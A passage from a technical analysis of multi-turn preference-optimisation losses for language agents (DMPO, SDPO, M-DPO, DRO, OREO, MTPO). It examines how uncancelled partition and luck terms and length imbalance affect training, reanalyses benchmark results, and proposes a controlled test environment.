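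CPL still measures advantages against the best policy under a penalty or entropy bonus, whereas a person would more naturally compare a decision with the best one available. In the two-branch example with a random reply, the trajectories (A, lucky state, good) and (A, unlucky state, either) contain only best choices, so a person judging this way would have no preference between them. The log-ratios imply a 60% probability of preferring the lucky one, because the penalised policy takes the bad action a quarter of the time, so the good action scores above that policy's average. This mismatch shrinks as $\beta$ falls.

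### Do people judge decisions?

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model and tested it on people. Participants learned to steer a delivery van across a grid, where moves cost money and reaching the destination earned 50 dollars. They then compared pairs of short drives, which produced 1,812 usable preferences from 50 people.

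The regret model predicted these choices with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for a model based on the reward collected during the drive and 0.69 for random guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the reward-based model. Even among pairs of drives with the same difference in reward, people tended to favour the drive that improved the van's position more.

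However, the van always moved as directed, so the experiment could not test whether people disregard luck. With deterministic transitions, a drive's summed advantage equals its reward plus the value of its final position minus that of its starting position. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats this quantity as a separate preference model because, unlike regret, it includes luck when transitions are random.

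The distinction matters for complete dialogues. If two dialogues start from the same prompt and both finish, the starting values cancel and the final values are zero, so the separate model compares only their returns, which depend partly on luck. Knox and colleagues' evidence shows that people care about where a partial segment leads, but not that they would overlook bad luck in a complete dialogue, such as an unhelpful answer to a sensible question.

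Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether developers can influence which of the two people judge. Showing participants the regret of each drive, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices fit the regret model better. The effect disappeared when participants learned the method in the delivery game and then judged a different game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the simpler method of adding up rewards did carry over. Changing only the question participants were asked had significant effects for only some preference models and settings.

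Hejna and colleagues got mixed results when they tested CPL on human preferences. They used 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset to train simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109, while two methods that first learn a reward model scored 87 and 89. On one walking dataset, CPL scored 48 and the other methods scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that that dataset's labels don't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

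### Why outcome labels don't fit

Knox and colleagues give an example in which labels based on outcomes don't show whether a gamble is worth taking. A safe action earns 0, and a gamble either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. If the higher return always wins the comparison, the labels rank a won gamble above the safe action and a lost gamble below it. These labels are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no training method can learn from them alone that the gamble is worth taking for 11 but not for 9.

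Labels based on regret would favour the safe action when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11, however the gamble turned out. But developers can't get these labels by reinterpreting outcome labels, because that leaves the loss unchanged. An assistant trained on which dialogue had the higher return still guesses the restaurant time 98% of the time.

The reverse mistake, fitting an ordinary reward model to labels that reflect regret, is less serious. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward, but Hejna and colleagues prove that using this advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

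### Learning one value per prompt: DRO

If a task supplies numerical rewards, developers can do without preferences and learn the missing value. In Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), Richemond and colleagues train a policy and a value network $V$ together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

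The data consist of single responses that any model may have produced in advance, and each response has a reward. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$ are the only solution if the data cover the same responses as the reference policy.

This works without computing the sum in $Z$ because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. In the opening example with responses A, B and C, each reward exceeds its scaled log-ratio by 0.514. With any other value of $V$, the probabilities needed to bring the loss to zero would add up to more or less than 1. For a given policy, the best $V$ is the average of the reward minus the scaled log-ratio. Unlike a direct estimate of $Z$, this doesn't require averaging $e^{r/\beta}$, which rare responses can dominate.

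An error in $V$ does affect the policy. If $V$ is too high, the loss pushes every log-ratio down, but the probabilities can't all fall together. Richemond and colleagues show that the resulting distortion in a response's log-probability is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\max_y\left|\big(V^{\pi}(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $V^{\pi}$ is the value that fits it best and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. The error therefore matters more when $\beta$ is small and when the trained policy has moved far from the data.

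In the restaurant example, suppose the data contain equal numbers of guesses and questions. If $V$ is fixed 0.05 too high, the trained policy guesses about 8% of the time instead of 12%. If it is 0.05 too low, the policy guesses about 17% of the time.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO, another method for individually rated responses, on single-turn responses from T5 language models. They say KTO assumes that the partition function is constant across a batch of prompts. With PaLM 2 as judge, DRO's responses won 63.4% of the time for a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% for a three-billion-parameter one. In a shorter run, using a single value for the whole batch lowered DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. Making the policy and the value share one network lowered it to 55.5%, so a separate value network seems worthwhile.

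One could apply DRO to a whole trajectory by using its return and the value of the first state. This is exact for deterministic transitions, but the first state's value can't account for random transitions that come later. In the two-branch example with a random reply, training on trajectories from the reference policy gives the good action in the lucky state a probability of about 70%, whereas the optimal probability is 75%.

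### Learning a value at every step: OREO

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, learn a value for every state a trajectory passes through. Their method, Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO), also uses previously collected trajectories with final rewards and needs no pairs. Write $\ell_t$ for the scaled log-ratio at step $t$, and $R_t$ for the reward from step $t$ onwards. The value network minimises

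$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_t) - R_t + \sum_{i\ge t}\ell_i\Big)^2,$$

and the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_t) - R_t + \ell_t + \mathrm{sg}\Big[\sum_{i>t}\ell_i\Big]\Big)^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Both come from the soft Bellman equation, summed from step $t$ to the end. Here sg stops gradients, so the error at step $t$ changes only the choice made there. The last term is an extra KL penalty that keeps training stable. A step is one token in the main version and one line of reasoning in a variant.

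Wang and colleagues state their theorems for deterministic transitions, but without the extra penalty, both losses still have zero expected gradient at the optimal policy and its values when replies are random. In the first turn of the two-branch example, after the model has chosen A, the target for its log-ratio under the optimal policy is the return minus both the later log-ratio and the starting value of 0.188. This target is 0.505 after a lucky reply and −0.188 after an unlucky one, and its average, 0.158, is exactly A's log-ratio under the optimal policy. Squared error fits the log-ratio to the average target, and stopping the gradient prevents later turns from absorbing the difference between lucky and unlucky replies.

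The value network will be imperfect in practice. An error at one state distorts the choices there, as in DRO, and OREO can make such an error at every step. Wang and colleagues found that treating whole lines of reasoning as steps worked slightly better on grade-school mathematics than treating tokens as steps, and they suggest that noisy token values may be the reason. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) adds that longer trajectories and training the value model both require more computation.

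On ALFWorld's household tasks, OREO succeeded in 79.1% of unfamiliar environments and DPO in 69.4%. On the MATH benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.5% with OREO and 49.2% with DPO. These results don't show that OREO gained from removing the effect of luck, because appending tokens to a mathematical solution is deterministic and Wang and colleagues treat ALFWorld as deterministic too.

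The OREO paper attributes the gain to better credit assignment, which means identifying the steps that led to success or failure. In one example, the learned value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after an incorrect reasoning step. The policy's log-ratios changed much less, although the two measures should agree at the optimum. OREO also did worse when it used only the first state's value instead of a value at every step.

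### Learning from preferences with MTPO

DRO and OREO need numerical rewards. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) instead learns values from comparisons of complete conversations. Its method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average once a KL penalty with coefficient $\alpha$ is included.

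The Q-value of a turn is the probability that the finished conversation wins against one by the current policy, less the penalties from that turn on. The opposing conversation starts from the original prompt, so the two need not share a later history. In each round $k$, MTPO updates the policy in every state:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q_k(s,a)},$$

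where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each state still has a normalising constant, but the update compares only actions within that state, so the constants of different states never need to cancel. Shani and colleagues prove that the method converges with exact Q-values, even when the environment is random.

Errors in the Q-values change the policy when they differ between actions in the same state, but the normalising constant absorbs any error that all the actions share. The practical version needs fresh conversations, a value network and a preference model trained in advance, whose mistakes carry over into the training target.

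MTPO's target also differs from expected return. Suppose the dialogue with the higher return always wins, as in the restaurant example. Guessing beats asking 60% of the time, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, MTPO converges to a policy that guesses 73% of the time. That policy is correct if the developer wants to win comparisons, but the policy with the best penalised return guesses only 12% of the time.

Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on dialogues in which a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student. A Flan-T5 judge preferred MTPO's conversations to those of multi-turn RLHF 56.7% of the time. Both methods beat baselines trained on feedback for single turns. The study didn't test DPO on whole trajectories, so its results don't show whether learning values works better than leaving the leftover term in the loss.

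### Why policy gradients avoid the problem

The practical version of MTPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods let the current policy act, then raise or lower the probability of its actions according to the rewards or preferences that follow. They don't need the partition function because they don't infer rewards from the formula for the optimal policy. Luck makes individual updates noisier, but the noise averages out over many conversations.

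These methods often subtract a value $V(s)$ from the reward to reduce noise. An error in this value does not bias the update if the actions come from the current policy, since

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s) = V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = 0.$$

Richemond and colleagues point out that this fails for data from another policy, which is why DRO needs an accurate $V$. A policy-gradient method can also become biased if it uses the value network's prediction for the rest of a conversation instead of the actual result.

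Recent agent research uses both approaches. Tree-GRPO, from 2025, trains search agents with online policy gradients, while Peng and colleagues used the DMPO loss for a command-line agent in 2026. Online training requires collecting new interactions throughout, which is easy with a code interpreter but slow and expensive with real users.

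## Do experiments show that the uncancelled term matters?

Learning state values or collecting new interactions takes more work than leaving the residual in the loss, so developers need to know how much harm the residual does. The experiments on DMPO, SDPO and M-DPO don't settle this, because each one also changes other things, such as the weight on each turn, the training pairs or the number of turns in the loss. The amount of text on each side of the comparison explains some of the most striking results better than the partition function does.

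### DMPO on simulated tasks

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each training pair contained a preferred trajectory from an expert and a rejected attempt by the fine-tuned model. Some attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The noisy setting used these flawed attempts as the rejected trajectories, while the clean setting used the remaining attempts.

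The baseline in the noisy setting applies the DPO loss to whole trajectories, as ETO does. The table gives rewards averaged over three random seeds. "Seen" tasks resemble the training tasks, and "unseen" tasks differ from them.

| Test tasks | Llama-2, DPO | Llama-2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
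| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but the average gain is only 0.006. The largest change in the table is a drop of 0.041 for Llama-2 on the seen ALFWorld tasks, which is about six tasks out of 140. Scores usually vary by less than 0.01 between seeds, but every seed uses the same test tasks. A success rate of 47% on 140 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04 from the choice of tasks alone. Comparing both losses on the same tasks removes some of that error, though probably not enough to make differences of 0.005 or 0.01 meaningful.

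In the clean setting, Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with ETO, using only Llama-2 and leaving out ALFWorld. DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop, against 0.698 for ETO. On ScienceWorld, it scored 0.724 against 0.685 on seen tasks, and 0.617 against 0.611 on unseen ones. Only the difference on seen ScienceWorld tasks is large. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, a much simpler method that adds the model's own successful attempts to the expert data and uses no preference loss, came close to DMPO on those tasks with 0.716, but scored only 0.543 on the unseen ones. ETO also collects new trajectories in several rounds, so its training pairs may have differed from DMPO's.

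In most cases, removing the flawed attempts from the data helped more than the new loss did. For Llama-2, it raised DMPO's score by 0.035 on WebShop, 0.105 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.033 on unseen ones.

### What produced DMPO's gains?

Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lower scores in the noisy setting partly to the partition function, which they say DPO cannot cancel. But if the simulators are deterministic, as their task description implies, the ETO loss has no uncancelled term for complete trajectories that start from the same state, so DMPO's advantage must come from something else.

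The weight on each turn is the most likely explanation. Shi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on WebShop and found that both models did best with a smaller value in the noisy setting and a larger one in the clean setting. Length normalisation cancels a constant $Z$ exactly for every value of $\gamma$, so the cancellation can't explain why some values work better. The weights can explain it because, as Shi and colleagues argue, a small $\gamma$ gives less weight to the repetitive late turns of flawed attempts.

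In their other experiment, Shi and colleagues divided the flawed ScienceWorld attempts into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral on each group. DPO's performance fell rapidly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. They attribute this stability to length normalisation.

However, normalisation can do very little when $\gamma$ is small. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted length is 2.00 for trajectories of both 14 and 50 turns, so dividing both sides by it only rescales $\beta$. The discount makes the difference here, because it limits the total weight on the log-ratios to about 2 for each trajectory, whereas the total weights in the ETO loss would be 14 and 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, normalisation has more effect, since the discounted lengths are 7.7 and 9.9. Keeping the discount and dropping the division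 would show which of the two matters, but Shi and colleagues did not run that experiment.

The tuning may also favour DMPO. Shi and colleagues searched over nine values of $\beta$ and ten of $\gamma$, which allows 90 combinations, whereas DPO has only $\beta$ to tune. They list training and test tasks but no separate validation tasks. If all combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of 90 would score about 0.005 higher than the best of nine. That is nearly the whole average gain in the noisy setting. DMPO would have this advantage only if they chose the combinations by the scores they report, and the paper doesn't say how they chose them.

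Finally, the preferred trajectories all come from experts and the rejected ones from the model. Training can therefore widen the margin between their summed log-ratios by learning to distinguish the expert's style from the model's, without learning which decisions led to a higher reward. This is especially easy if the rejected text is repetitive. Once that margin is wide, the loss has almost no gradient, so the turn that caused the failure gets little further correction. Putting more weight on early turns could help with this problem even in a task where every partition term cancels.

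### ETO and DMPO with an unpredictable partner

Kong and colleagues provide a better comparison of the two losses in their 2025 paper on SDPO. They trained ETO and DMPO on the same pairs of dialogues and had invented neither method. They used the SOTOPIA benchmark, which puts two agents with private goals into a social situation such as a negotiation. GPT-4o rates how far each agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The partner is a language model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so its replies are random and the luck term is generally not zero.

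The table gives average goal scores for agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. In the first column, the agent talks to a copy of itself, and in the other two, its partner is GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Own copy | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert dialogues | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 |
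| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

ETO and DMPO are practically tied. With Mistral as the base model, DMPO leads by 0.04 in self-chat and 0.03 with GPT-4o. On the harder SOTOPIA scenarios, DMPO leads by 0.27 in self-chat but trails by 0.57 with GPT-4o and 0.28 with GPT-4o-mini. DMPO's loss, which was designed to remove the partition function, shows no consistent benefit.

The tie suggests only that DMPO's weights and normalisation make little difference on this task. It does not show that the luck term is harmless, because neither loss removes it. If Kong and colleagues used the misprinted weights from their appendix, their DMPO baseline was also closer to ETO than the original DMPO is.

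SDPO's lead is harder to dismiss, but Kong and colleagues report a single test run. If individual goal scores have a standard deviation of 2 (the true value may differ), the difference between two averages over 450 self-chat tasks has a standard error of about 0.13, so SDPO's lead of 0.27 over ETO would be about two standard errors. They say that repeated evaluations gave stable numbers, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

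SDPO and ETO use the same unsuccessful dialogues, but ETO's successful ones start from scratch instead of from a branch point. GPT-4o both selects SDPO's segments and grades the final dialogues, so some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's preferences. SDPO's agents also write more, averaging about 535 words per dialogue with GPT-4o as the partner, compared with 499 for ETO and 486 for DMPO. When Kong and colleagues stopped the dialogues after ten turns, SDPO's average fell to 486 words but it still scored higher, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

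### What the segment lengths show

Kong and colleagues tested the effect of segment length by varying the number of messages in the two segments while branching from the same histories. A segment of three messages contains two by the agent, and a segment of five contains three.

| Rejected segment | Preferred segment | Goal, self-chat | Goal, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
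| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o's choice | Same length | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| All remaining | All remaining | 8.19 | 7.97 |

In the collapsed runs, the trained model could no longer hold a normal conversation. Kong and colleagues think the poor results for unequal lengths support their theory that a constant $Z$ cancels only between segments of equal length. They also suggest that performance improves as the lengths become more similar because less of $Z$ remains uncancelled.

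The theory makes a definite prediction about what remains. Let $m$ be the preferred segment's summed scaled log-ratios minus the rejected segment's, and let $n_w$ and $n_l$ be the numbers of agent turns in the two segments. With a constant $Z$, the preference probability should be

$$\sigma\big(m + \beta\log Z\,(n_w-n_l)\big),$$

and a loss without the second term leaves out a fixed offset. This offset doesn't fit the results:

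- It has the same size for segments of one and three messages as for three and five, because the preferred side has one extra agent turn in both cases. The self-chat scores nevertheless differ by 0.30.
- Swapping the two lengths reverses its sign but not its size, yet training collapses only when the rejected segment is longer.
- If rewards are never negative, $\log Z$ is at least zero. Restoring the offset when the rejected segment is longer would then require a larger gap between the log-ratios, so leaving it out should make training gentler.

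An imbalance in the amount of text explains the pattern better. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every agent turn by 10, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the rejected segment has two agent turns and the preferred one has one, the rejected segment's $\beta$-weighted sum falls by 2 and the preferred segment's by 1. The margin grows by 1, so the loss goes down, although the model has only learned to make every agent turn in the dataset less likely. The lost probability has to go to other text, which may be meaningless. The loss limits this process only through its gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows.

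When the preferred segment is longer, training can reduce the loss by making all the turns more likely. This does much less damage because no probability can exceed 1. It also resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred dialogues, which gave Kong and colleagues almost the same scores. The agent scored 7.77 in self-chat and 7.68 with GPT-4o when trained with one rejected and three preferred messages, and 7.76 and 7.65 when only fine-tuned.

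The same imbalance may explain why DPO did worse with longer rejected trajectories in ScienceWorld. In SOTOPIA, ETO doesn't collapse on complete dialogues of unequal length, probably because the preferred dialogue is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, so the effects partly offset each other.

Xiong and colleagues saw a collapse in mathematics, where no residual remains because their tool is deterministic and the trajectories are complete. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, their models lost their reasoning ability after a few training steps, while rates of $2\times10^{-7}$ and $4\times10^{-7}$ worked well. They explain that once the rejected response becomes very unlikely, its gradient dominates and training mostly unlearns it. Kong and colleagues also used a rate of $10^{-6}$ for Llama, though a rate too high for one model may suit another.

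None of this proves that imbalance caused SDPO's collapsed runs. A direct test would add a trainable constant to the margin in the run with three rejected messages and one preferred message. If a missing $\beta\log Z$ were the cause, the constant should prevent the collapse. Dividing each side by its number of agent turns would test the other explanation, because lowering every turn's log-probability by the same amount would then leave the margin unchanged.

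The last row of the table also fits poorly with the claim that SDPO works because it eliminates $Z$. That variant uses SDPO's own pairs but includes everything from the branch point to the end of the dialogue. Both segments in a pair start from the same point and run to the end, so only the luck term should remain. The variant scored 8.19 in self-chat, whereas the shorter segments scored 8.56 even though their end values need not cancel. Longer segments contain more luck and also more harmless turns whose probability the loss lowers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

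Credit assignment can make a large difference even when no partition function is involved. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains a Qwen2.5-7B model with reinforcement learning on rewards for individual messages. On the harder SOTOPIA scenarios, the agent's goal score was 5.61 when every message received the score of the whole dialogue, and 7.21 when a language model judged how much each message had contributed. The method never solves for a reward in terms of the policy, so it has no log-partition term to cancel. SDPO's selected segments may also help by improving credit assignment.

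### M-DPO and the effect of masking

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested M-DPO on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder ones. The models could write and run Python code for up to six rounds. The researchers trained them over three iterations, generating new trajectories each time and choosing the preferred ones by checking the final answer.

Their unmasked baseline also trains on the interpreter's output. They also tested M-KTO, a multi-turn version of KTO that rates each trajectory separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, then MATH.

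| Base model | Before preference training | Unmasked DPO | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beats the unmasked version in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of a single score is about one point on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, so one such difference would be weak evidence, but eight in the same direction are fairly convincing. The results show that a model shouldn't learn to predict its tool's output. They show nothing about the values of intermediate states, because those cancel in this task with or without masking.

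The comparison with M-KTO is more relevant. M-KTO compares a trajectory's summed log-ratios with an average taken over other prompts, so the value of the trajectory's own starting state does not cancel. M-DPO beats M-KTO by almost two points on Gemma-1.1 but by less than one point on the other models, and it trails slightly on GSM8K with CodeGemma. If the uncancelled starting value does harm here, the effect is usually small. However, the two losses also have different shapes, and M-KTO doesn't match trajectories in pairs, so the gap may have other causes. In a single-turn test by Richemond and colleagues, using one value for a whole batch of prompts lowered the win rate. This is better evidence that a log-partition term can matter, but it too concerns only the term at the prompt.

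Other choices in the training process had effects at least as large as masking. With Gemma-1.1, Xiong and colleagues made the following changes to M-DPO one at a time:

| Change | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Reference policy stays fixed | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| 6 sampled trajectories per problem instead of 30 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
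| Trajectories from the current policy only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| Extra loss that raises the preferred trajectory's probability | 81.7 | 49.5 |

The derivation assumes a fixed reference policy, which gives the lowest scores. Updating the reference, as in REFUEL, lets the model keep moving towards higher reward. Benchmarks measure reward without the KL penalty, so the policy that best satisfies the original objective need not score best. Benchmark scores alone may therefore not show whether training with a given loss achieved that objective.

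Studies with random simulated users have similar confounds. REFUEL differs from the DPO baseline in both the form of the loss and the source of the histories. SWEET-RL no longer outperformed whole-trajectory DPO when its critic was not given the reference solution.

### The benchmarks since 2024

These figures are out of date as measures of what language agents can do. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reports a newer SOTOPIA self-chat goal score of 9.08 for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four runs. That agent reasons before it speaks, and it scored 8.43 after fine-tuning on examples, before any reinforcement learning. SDPO's agent started at 7.81 and reached 8.56.

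The untuned models also score differently in the two papers. Llama-3.1-8B has a self-chat goal score of 6.99 in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* and 7.24 in the tests by Kong and colleagues, who changed the prompt format. GPT-4o scores 8.19 in the first and 7.90 in the second. These gaps are about as large as SDPO's lead over ETO, so one can't rank the losses by comparing scores across papers.

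Recent work on WebShop and ALFWorld has largely turned to reinforcement learning. *PTGPO* (2026) compares its method with closed models, prompting methods and four reinforcement learning algorithms, none of which is a version of DPO. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) use the same categories of baselines. The first covers all three environments used for DMPO, and the second covers two of them.

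The evaluation rules also differ between papers. On WebShop, Shi and colleagues report average reward, which gives partial credit for a product that matches only some of the requirements. *Act First, Reason Later* (2026) counts a WebShop attempt as a success only if it gets a full score, and it tests on 100 shopping goals from a custom split. It also ends ALFWorld episodes after 30 turns, while *PTGPO* and *Depth Before Breadth* allow 50. These differences alone make a higher success rate in a newer paper weak evidence about DMPO, and the newer papers also use stronger base models.

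### A test that would isolate the term

A decisive experiment needs an environment small enough to calculate every soft value exactly. Research on value estimation already uses such environments. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a 15-state chain in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and solves linear equations to get the true values. For preference losses, a short artificial dialogue would work better, since its states can contain the whole history. With two possible actions and two possible replies at each of six turns, there are 1,365 states in which the model acts. The soft Bellman equation gives all their values in one backward pass.

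The experiment should vary the randomness without changing the best policy. One way is to have each reply add $\delta$ to the return or subtract it, with equal probability, whatever the model does next. The expected value of every action, and therefore the optimal policy, is then the same for any $\delta$, and only the luck term changes. At $\delta = 0$, the replies still differ in wording, so the experiment also tests whether random text causes problems when it doesn't affect the return.

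Because the values are known, researchers can add the luck term back into the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m + L(\tau^w) - L(\tau^l)\Big),$$

where $m$ is now the difference in summed scaled log-ratios between the complete trajectories. Training the same model on the same pairs with and without $L$ changes nothing except the uncancelled term.

We can calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose the model chooses between A and B, A's expected return is 1 higher than B's, $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. One random reply follows, and the model has no further choices. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, the policies are as follows.

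| Effect of the reply, δ | Probability of A, ordinary loss | Probability of A, luck added back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 2 | 63% | 73% |

Luck makes the comparisons less consistent, which has the same effect on the ordinary loss as a smaller difference between A and B. The policy therefore stays too close to the reference. Training runs should reproduce these percentages before anyone relies on the method in a larger environment.

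Researchers could control for length separately by adding filler turns after B, in which the model writes something that affects neither the reward nor later replies. Since A usually wins, the rejected trajectories will tend to be longer. The filler should follow B whether B wins or loses, because adding it only to losing trajectories would mean the labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. Repeating the experiment with the filler after A would tend to make the preferred trajectories longer instead. The training pairs should also leave out some possible responses, as real datasets do, so that training can shift probability towards them.

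| Luck | Trajectory lengths | Most likely cause if the ordinary loss misses the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | Too little data or poor optimisation |
| None | Unequal | Imbalance in the amount of text, since every state value cancels |
| Present | Equal | The luck term, if adding it back closes the gap |
| Present | Unequal | Both, in proportions that the other three conditions help to estimate |

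The same experiment should include DMPO and a version of it that keeps the discount but drops length normalisation. Each loss should get the same number of tuning trials. Both trajectories in a pair should come from the reference policy, which removes the difference in style between experts and models. Researchers can calculate the expected return and KL penalty of each trained policy exactly, without sampling test dialogues, and repeat the training with many seeds.

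A rougher version could be run on SOTOPIA by using ETO to train one agent on dialogues collected with the partner's temperature at 0.7 and another on dialogues collected with it at zero. Lowering the temperature also changes what the partner tends to say, so a difference between the two agents might not come from the luck term. One could directly estimate how much luck the original pairs contained by sampling several partner replies after each agent turn and continuing the dialogue from each.
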